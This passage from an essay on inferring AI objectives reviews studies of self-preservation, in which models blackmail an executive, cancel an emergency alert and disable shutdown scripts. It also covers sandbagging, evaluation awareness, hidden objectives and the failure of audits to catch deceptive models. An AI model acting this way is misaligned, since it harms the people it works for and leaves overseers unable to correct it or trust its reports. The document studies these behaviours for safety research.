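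Tomasik's extreme case is an AI with a perfect representation of human values, written as a utility function V. If an error reverses the sign, the AI maximises −V and deliberately creates whatever humans regard as worst. The more accurately its designers have specified V, the worse the result. He compares this to an email during Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. An aide, Charles Delavan, meant to warn colleagues that a message asking for a password change was illegitimate, but typed "legitimate". Hackers got into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

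Tomasik considers a second case slightly more realistic. People ask an AI to create as many happy minds as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the minds it creates suffer from severe depression or anxiety. He expects much less suffering per mind than after a sign error, because the suffering is a side effect of what the AI does rather than its goal.

People's concern for animals can misfire similarly. Tomasik cites reports of Buddhist organisations that bought birds to free them, while hunters waited to recapture the birds. This trade existed only because people cared about them.

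Tomasik uses a simple calculation to argue that near misses matter even when they are improbable. Suppose the future will by default contain one millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI that opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth, while an AI with the sign reversed would add almost all the rest. If the chance of a reversal is greater than one in a million, giving the AI this concern increases expected suffering. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic, and it counts only suffering. Someone who also values happiness could accept a larger risk, because an AI that succeeded might create a lot of it.

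In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) responds to the same danger by arguing that designers should keep an AI far from any design that could create a hyperexistential risk. He defines this as the risk of an outcome worse than everyone dying quickly and the universe then filling with paperclips. An AI that maximises V is close to such a design, because a single sign error would make it minimise V. It is also open to extortion, because someone could threaten it with the outcome that scores lowest on V.

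Designers could try to guard against a flipped sign by adding a decoy to the AI's objective. The objective would treat somebody writing a certain meaningless string of characters on a piece of paper as the worst possible event. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which would be no worse for people than filling it with paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail because the AI would notice that the event could hardly happen unless its own objective mentioned it, and would remove the decoy when it designed its successor. He suggests choosing an event that would occasionally happen anyway, and giving it a small enough weight that the AI doesn't devote all its effort to preventing it.

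For early AIs, he prefers the more basic solution of leaving out a full account of human values. Designers could give the AI limited tasks and have it avoid any impact its operators haven't approved. People who label examples for it could mark both death and fates worse than death as "bad", without telling it which is worse. Reversing the AI's objective would then not direct it towards the worst outcomes, because it would have no description of them.

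If an AI built on this advice spared a town, someone using the restraint argument would conclude that it was concerned for the residents, even though its designers had deliberately left that concern out. The residents could still be better off with this AI than with one whose objective included a detailed but slightly wrong account of what was good for them.

There are several replies to the worry that near misses are worse than indifference. Tomasik points out that error-correcting memory, and separate teams that each specify the objective, could make a simple sign error very unlikely. Yudkowsky argues that only a narrow range of objectives would lead to fates worse than death. Most simple objectives would lead an AI to kill everyone, so designers have a better chance of avoiding the worse outcomes than of avoiding extinction.

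An AI that is indifferent to humans may also cause severe suffering. A paperclip maximiser might run simulations of humans and animals in unbearable pain if these helped with its calculations, and its objective would give it no reason not to. An AI with slightly distorted human values might at least avoid the worst kinds of agony. Tomasik accepts this and has no firm opinion about which kind of AI would cause more suffering overall.

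He also argues that the danger may not fall steadily as alignment research advances. A near miss is very unlikely without any such research, because nobody is aiming at human values, and impossible with perfect research. The danger peaks somewhere in between, and nobody knows whether current research is before or past that peak.

### Mistaking indifference for malice

Observers trying to work out an AI's attitude to humans also have to allow for a bias in their own judgment. Joshua Knobe's 2003 experiment, mentioned in the discussion of side effects, presented 78 people in a Manhattan park with a story about a company chairman. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and wants only profit. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers.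 Half the participants were given the same story with "harm" changed to "help".

In both versions, the chairman is equally indifferent to the environment and says so. Yet 82 per cent said he had harmed it intentionally when the programme did harm, while only 23 per cent said he had helped it intentionally when the programme did good.

If people judge AIs in the same way, they will be more likely to call a town's destruction intentional than its survival, even when the AI gave the residents no thought in either case. The participants may have meant only that the chairman knew what would happen and deserved blame. But an observer can easily infer "it wanted them dead" from "it did this intentionally".

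Mistaking an indifferent AI for a hostile one could lead people to choose the wrong response. In the worked example, the indifferent AI levels the town to save 2 units, or 40 million dollars. If the government paid 60 million towards building on the empty site, this AI would build there 88 per cent of the time. A hostile AI with ρ = −1 would still level the town almost every time, and would prefer the empty site only if the subsidy exceeded 240 million. A government that made this mistake might conclude that paying was pointless, when 60 million dollars would probably have saved the town.

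## What tests of current AI systems show about their objectives

The AIs in the examples so far could have had any objective. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in a particular way, and an observer's prior about their objectives should reflect that training. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. They then train it on human feedback, rewarding the kinds of answer that people rate highly. An agent like Gallow's Sia, whose desires are random, is a poor guide to what this process produces.

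A model can learn behaviours as well as facts from text. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations of an invented AI called PRISM-4. The documents described PRISM-4's behaviour, such as flattering its users, but did not demonstrate it. When a prompt told the model that it was PRISM-4, the model behaved as the documents described. Ordinary training text also contains a great deal of writing about AIs, including some that are kind and others that take over the world.

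Human writing may contain patterns of concern for others as well as self-interest. Fortune (2026) reports University of California research in which AI models acted to preserve other models. One suggested explanation is that the models reproduce a human instinct to protect others. The researchers also raise the possibility of "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". Such an aversion would give humans some weight in the models' objectives if the models count humans as agents. A pattern copied from human writing might apply only in situations that resemble the text it came from.

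Human feedback affects the likelihoods as well as the prior, because people reward a model for considerate behaviour whatever its objective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raises the prior probability of concern for humans from 10 to 50 per cent, and that 95 per cent of concerned models spare the town, but so do 60 per cent of indifferent ones, because training has rewarded restraint in them too. Sparing the town then raises the probability of concern only from 50 to 61 per cent, while levelling it lowers the probability to 11 per cent. The destructive choice now changes the probability more than the careful one, whereas the careful choice changed it much more in the earlier worked example. This gives researchers a reason to look for harmful behaviour.

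### Harm to avoid replacement

*AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes tests that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published in June 2025. The tests placed 16 leading models in simulated companies. Each model worked as an email agent, usually with a harmless goal such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. In one scenario, it found emails showing that an executive called Kyle planned to shut it down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. Five models from five developers blackmailed Kyle in 79 to 96 per cent of runs.

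In a more extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring the emergency services. The models cancelled it in about 60 per cent of runs on average. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 65 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

The researchers also varied the models' reasons for causing harm:

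| Situation | Result | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| No threat of replacement and no conflict over goals | Almost no blackmail or leaking of secrets | The models harm people for its own sake, or at random |
| The company's plans conflict with the model's goal, but nothing threatens the model | All 16 models leaked secrets at least sometimes, in 4 to 100 per cent of runs | The models cause harm only to protect themselves |
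| A new model with the same goals will replace the model | High rates of harm | The models cause harm only to protect their goals |

By the earlier test for means and ends, the first row suggests that the harm was a means, because the blackmail disappeared when the reason for it did. The third row is less conclusive. Claude Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that it could not verify the claim that its successor would have the same priorities, so a model that cared only about its goal might still have resisted replacement.

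A model might cancel the alert even if it gave Kyle some weight. Suppose his death lowers human welfare by 10 units, as the loss of the town did in the worked example, and the model would lose 5 units by being replaced. A model with ρ = 0.3 values his death at −3 and its own replacement at −5, so at β = 2 it cancels the alert 98 per cent of the time. Destruction is stronger evidence of indifference when an AI would have lost little by holding back, and here the model could have lost everything it might have gone on to do. But if the model believed the situation was real, its choice does show that its concern for Kyle was too weak to protect him.

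Claude Sonnet 3.7's restraint is just as hard to interpret. It may have given Kyle's life a lot of weight, or it may have put little value on its own survival, in which case it lost almost nothing by letting the alert through. It also leaked secrets in only 4 per cent of runs when its goal conflicted with the company's, which fits either a model with strong scruples or one that was not pursuing its assigned goal very hard. The experiment set what would happen to the model but not how much that mattered to it, so premise 2, that a harmful method was available at a smaller loss to the model, is in doubt.

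The scenarios also left the models few alternatives to blackmail. In some versions, emails revealed that other employees had already tried to change Kyle's mind and failed. Salib expects that many models would otherwise have tried persuasion first, so the blackmail rate doesn't predict what they would do in an ordinary office. An affair, a deadline and a series of failed appeals also make a familiar kind of story, and a model trained on human writing might just be continuing it. Salib points out that the prompts pushed the models less than those in earlier experiments, one of which told AIs to treat only their goal as important. This only partly answers the objection, because the plot alone can still suggest blackmail.

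The models' written reasoning generally supported the strategic interpretation. DeepSeek-R1, for example, wrote that stopping the alert was severe but would guarantee that the executive could not wipe the model. Salib warns that such reasoning may not accurately reflect what caused the action. He gives more weight to the difference between the rates with and without a threat, which would exist even if the models had written nothing.

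### Resisting shutdown

An AI might harm people to stay switched on, so researchers have also tested whether models resist shutdown when nobody would be hurt. Palisade Research asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

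Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0 per cent of runs for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted in 67 per cent of runs when also told to comply even if shutdown interrupted its task, and still resisted in 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

These figures could reflect a wish to survive, or confusion about which of two instructions came first. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) separates the two by changing what the prompt asked of another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, over 1,000 runs in each condition:

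| Instructions | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Finish the problems, with no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before every other instruction, and the model should keep using the command | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down only after submitting the answers | 100% |

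The 7 per cent in the first row overstates the resistance, because the researchers counted any other action as a failure to comply. Gemini often tried to submit its answers early or save its work, as a person might before a power cut. But it also sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run, even after a warning that it must comply.

The last two rows are strong evidence against a powerful drive to survive, because such a drive should persist after the model has finished its maths. Given the same clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each. But a thousand runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and the researchers accept that resistance could reappear in a larger sample or a modified scenario. They also found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than their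 own, and concluded that models are too sensitive to wording for this test to measure a mild preference for survival.

Thorstad thinks the results are weak evidence about whether future AIs would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. Palisade tested only one task, which involved no significant harm, and most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were clarified came from one of the thirteen models. He also cites the Google DeepMind results, in which clearer instructions eliminated the resistance. Those results may not apply to Grok 4, which resisted the most in Palisade's tests and was not among the three models Google DeepMind tested.

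A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. The commenter argued that a model can work out that shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goal, but give higher priority to following explicit instructions. A clear order would then override the reasoning without removing it, and developers can't write an order against every harmful plan that the same reasoning might produce. One of the post's authors replied that the results require only a narrow version of this reasoning, in which the model needs to stay on to finish its current task. The author said that a general tendency to preserve itself might exist too, but that this experiment was no evidence for one. The commenter saw no real difference between the two, because a general tendency would be the same reasoning applied to more tasks.

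Under both explanations, survival is a means and not an end. They also show how obedience can look like concern for people. A language model that spares a town might be following what it takes to be its operators' wishes. If so, an order to destroy the town could remove its restraint as completely as a clear order removed Gemini's resistance. Its objective would depend on what the operators wanted and would give the residents no weight of their own.

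### Changing one fact at a time

In a March 2026 post on designing tests of models' motives, Gerson and Aditya describe another apparent case of self-preservation. DeepSeek R1 took an arithmetic test after reading that if it scored above 50 per cent, its developers would not deploy it and would make it unlearn what it knew. It could score nearly 100 per cent, but it scored 50 per cent or below in 60.5 per cent of runs.

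R1's reasoning revealed a simpler explanation. According to the documentation, the developers wanted to determine whether the model could be deployed, and R1 often inferred from this that they wanted it to score low enough for deployment. Gerson and Aditya removed that sentence and clarified that the passage about the consequences was not an instruction to the model. R1's rate of deliberate low scores then fell to 4.2 per cent, close to its rate of accidental failure. For o3 the rate fell from 31.6 per cent to zero, but this is harder to interpret because outsiders can't read o3's full reasoning.

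Gerson and Aditya, who had built more than 20 such environments, recommend that tests have clear instructions and a realistic setting, without hinting at the behaviour being tested. In one of their early designs, a model had to report on every file in a folder. One file held a note, supposedly from an earlier copy of the model, urging it to omit the note from its report to avoid retraining. If the model did so, researchers could not tell whether it wanted to avoid retraining or was following the note's advice. The emails about Kyle's affair raise a similar doubt, although they did not recommend blackmail.

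They also recommend choosing behaviour that training would not predict, which makes kindness harder to study than cheating. If a model acts honestly or protects somebody, training by its developers is always a possible explanation and is hard to rule out. That training may have produced real concern, but the behaviour then adds little to what an observer already expected.

In a companion post, Aditya and Gerson tested for a protective act in a scenario closer to the restraint argument than the self-preservation tests are. A model had to make a company's email to investors as compelling as possible. Among the company's files, it found a legal review showing that the main client, a security agency in Myanmar, used the product to watch and target an ethnic minority. The open model Kimi K2.5 disclosed its concerns in the email 65 per cent of the time, which worked against its task, while DeepSeek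 v3.2 never did.

Kimi might have been concerned for the people under surveillance, for the investors or for the law, or it might have thought that its instructions called for disclosure. Aditya and Gerson tested these explanations by changing the files. When the legal review contained nothing alarming, disclosure fell to zero. When they removed only the ethical content, it fell to 35 per cent, about three times the drop from any other single change. It fell to about 3 per cent only when they removed several possible motives together. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made a difference only after they had removed some of the stronger motives.

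So Kimi seems to have acted for several reasons, like the donor in Ward and colleagues' example, who gives to charity partly to help and partly to save tax. Its concern was also narrower than its words suggested. It disclosed the problem in 88 per cent of runs when the email was going to the company's board, but in only 29 per cent when it was going to a reporter, 23 per cent for a regulator and 11 per cent for landlords. A model whose only objective was to protect the people under surveillance would have had good reason to tell a reporter or a regulator. Kimi more often told the people with money at stake, so it may have been protecting mostly investors.

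An observer who saw only the original scenario could not have known this. Kimi's own explanations would not have helped much, since they included many motives at once and the one mentioned most often did not have the largest effect. Changing the scenario's facts is more reliable, but each change can alter more than the researcher intends. Removing the ethical content, for example, might also make the legal problem look less serious.

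*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, argues more generally that concerning behaviour alone cannot establish that a model is misaligned, because it can have benign causes such as confusion. Its method, applied in six environments, is to form hypotheses about the cause and test them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports the further criticism that researchers find alarming behaviour by searching for it, so nobody knows how common it is in ordinary use.

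What an agent does not need can also narrow down its motives. OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) inferred the agents' motive partly from what the agents already had and so did not need to steal.

### Models that suspect a test

In all of these experiments with invented scenarios, the model may realise that the scenario isn't real, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This matters for the restraint argument because a model that suspects a test may behave well for strategic reasons, like an AI that holds back because it fears retaliation.

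In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, the researchers sometimes asked the models to consider before acting whether they were being evaluated. Salib reports that the models blackmailed, leaked and killed less often in the runs where they suspected a test. He infers that models able to tell tests from reality are likely to behave worse in reality. The comparison supports him, but the researchers did not control which runs aroused suspicion, so those runs may have differed in other ways. For instance, a model that reasoned for longer might have been both more suspicious and more careful.

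A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour look worse. Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro itself classify the reasoning that followed the shutdown message, and people checked a sample. In 33 per cent of the runs where Gemini did not comply at once, it wondered whether the message was part of the real challenge. An advance warning left fewer failures, and Gemini wondered this in 89 per cent of them. A model that believes it is solving a puzzle may disable a shutdown script because it thinks that is the solution. Gerson and Aditya give a similar example from a guessing game in which the program's code revealed where the answer was stored. Some models read the answer, but they may have taken it for a clue, since no competent tester would leave it there by accident.

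In the 2026 experiment with the investors' email, Kimi mentioned the possibility of a test in fewer than 10 per cent of runs. Aditya and Gerson excluded those runs from their analysis, although Kimi behaved almost the same way in them as in the others. They distinguish between noticing that a setting is artificial and working out what the testers want to measure. Noticing the artificial setting alone doesn't reveal which behaviour would make a model look good, so the model's choices may still be informative.

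The figures from 2025 and 2026 come from different models and scenarios, and one set covers only failures to comply, so they don't show that models are becoming less likely to suspect a test. They also count only suspicions that the models wrote down. If training discouraged models from mentioning tests, the figures would fall even if the models suspected tests just as often.

How much suspicion weakens the evidence depends on what an indifferent AI does when it suspects a test. If it then always spares the town, suspicion has the same effect as the threat of an army. Suspecting a test in 10 per cent of scenarios cuts the likelihood ratio from 56 to 8.6, suspecting one in 30 per cent cuts it to 3.2, and suspecting one in 90 per cent cuts it to 1.1. Harm done in a suspected test is also much weaker evidence, because the AI may believe that nobody is really there to be hurt.

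### Choices between written outcomes

Researchers can ask a model directly which of two outcomes it prefers, instead of staging a scenario. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) with 23 models and 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B".

They put each question to the model 20 times, ten times in each order, and used the answers to estimate a utility for every outcome. In their formula, the probability that a model prefers x to y is:

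P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² measures how much that utility varies from one answer to the next. Φ converts the result into a probability, using the normal distribution. If μₓ is 1 higher than μᵧ and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84 per cent of the time. As with the softmax rule, the model chooses more consistently when its options differ more in average utility.

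The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's choices correctly predicted 92.0 per cent of the preferences held back from the fitting, compared with 50.3 per cent for random answers. The largest models had circular preferences, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples. Larger models were generally more consistent, which the researchers take as a sign that value systems emerge as models grow.

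Researchers can turn utilities of this kind into exchange rates. For example, if a model were indifferent between its own continued operation and curing ten sick people, it would value its operation as much as ten cures. Mazeika and colleagues report cases in which models valued themselves above humans. In terms of the worked example, an exchange rate between human lives and some other good is an estimate of ρ based on asking the model questions rather than watching what it does.

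An exchange rate is the point at which a model's choice between two outcomes is evenly balanced, and the estimate is least secure there. Averaging over both orders removes the advantage of coming first, but it also makes a model that is swayed by the order look like one with balanced preferences. For example, a model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome in ten of its 20 answers, exactly as if it were indifferent between them. A researcher therefore can't tell from the average alone whether the model values the two outcomes equally. Reporting the results for each order separately would help.

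The model also gives up nothing by giving these answers. It loses no money when it chooses a stranger's survival over 5,000 dollars, whereas a model that swerved round a pig in *HarvestBench* at least used up fuel within the game. Its answers might be consistent because it is describing a consistent character, such as the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. They don't show whether that character's preferences would govern the model's actions, and Kimi's stated reasons were a poor guide to what changed its behaviour.

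Mazeika and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the utilities from a model's internal activity while it processed each outcome. The probes did little better than chance on a small model, but on larger ones they were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities. So the ranking of outcomes is present inside the large models before they give an answer. These models are therefore unlikely to invent their preferences afresh for each question, but they could be representing the ranking of a character they are only playing.

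### Audits with a known answer

Nobody knows the true objective of GPT-4o or Kimi, so researchers can't check what they infer about it. An auditing game avoids this problem. One team trains a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is.

In a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. Anthropic later gave the same model to AI agents that could talk to it, search its training data and examine its internal activity. A single agent found the objective 13 per cent of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent, mainly because single agents tended to fixate on their first idea. Access to the training data and internal activity, beyond the model's behaviour, was key to winning this game. But the researchers had developed their agents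 using this same model, so the agents might do less well on a new one.

*AuditBench* compares ways of finding hidden behaviours in 56 models. Each model has one of 14 such behaviours, and further training made the models less likely to confess when asked. An AI investigator could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. It found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs through conversation alone. This rose to 58.0 per cent with the most effective additional tool, which used another AI to write the openings of many different texts for the model to complete. Tools that examined the model's internal activity were less effective, and some did worse than conversation alone.

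Two of the behaviours are especially relevant to the restraint argument. Some models cared strongly about animal welfare and withheld information from users who might harm animals. They did this with anyone who raised the subject, and the investigator discovered it through conversation in 60 of 64 runs. Other models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everybody else, which conversation rarely revealed. Restraint that an AI showed only to people who could punish it would be similarly hard to detect, because it would also depend on who was asking.

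A tool that prompted the models to write the user's side of a conversation did expose the second group. The models invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to test. It then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with one model and 14 of 16 with another.

Looking inside a model can also mislead. One tool altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have. Investigators who used it succeeded only 22.3 per cent of the time. Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest kind of training and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. Nobody knows which kind of training produces models more like one that acquired a hidden objective by itself.

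Models that don't try to hide their sabotage are easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A human working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and did not accuse either of the two harmless models. The researchers conclude that the audit would probably detect it if current Claude models were overtly trying to sabotage the company.

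Auditors did much worse against models designed to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which auditors had to find out which of five models were "sandbagging", or hiding how capable they were. Two were sandbagging. The other three were harmless, but the opposing team had given some of them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to arouse suspicion. After 160 hours, the auditors had caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three harmless models. Once they were allowed to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly rather than one.

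Sandbagging, in which an AI hides its abilities, threatens premise 2. An observer may conclude that the AI couldn't have levelled the town when it chose not to. An observer who wrongly believes that an AI is sandbagging will mistake inability for restraint. Taylor and colleagues found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to the kind of question it was failing always brought out its full ability. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.
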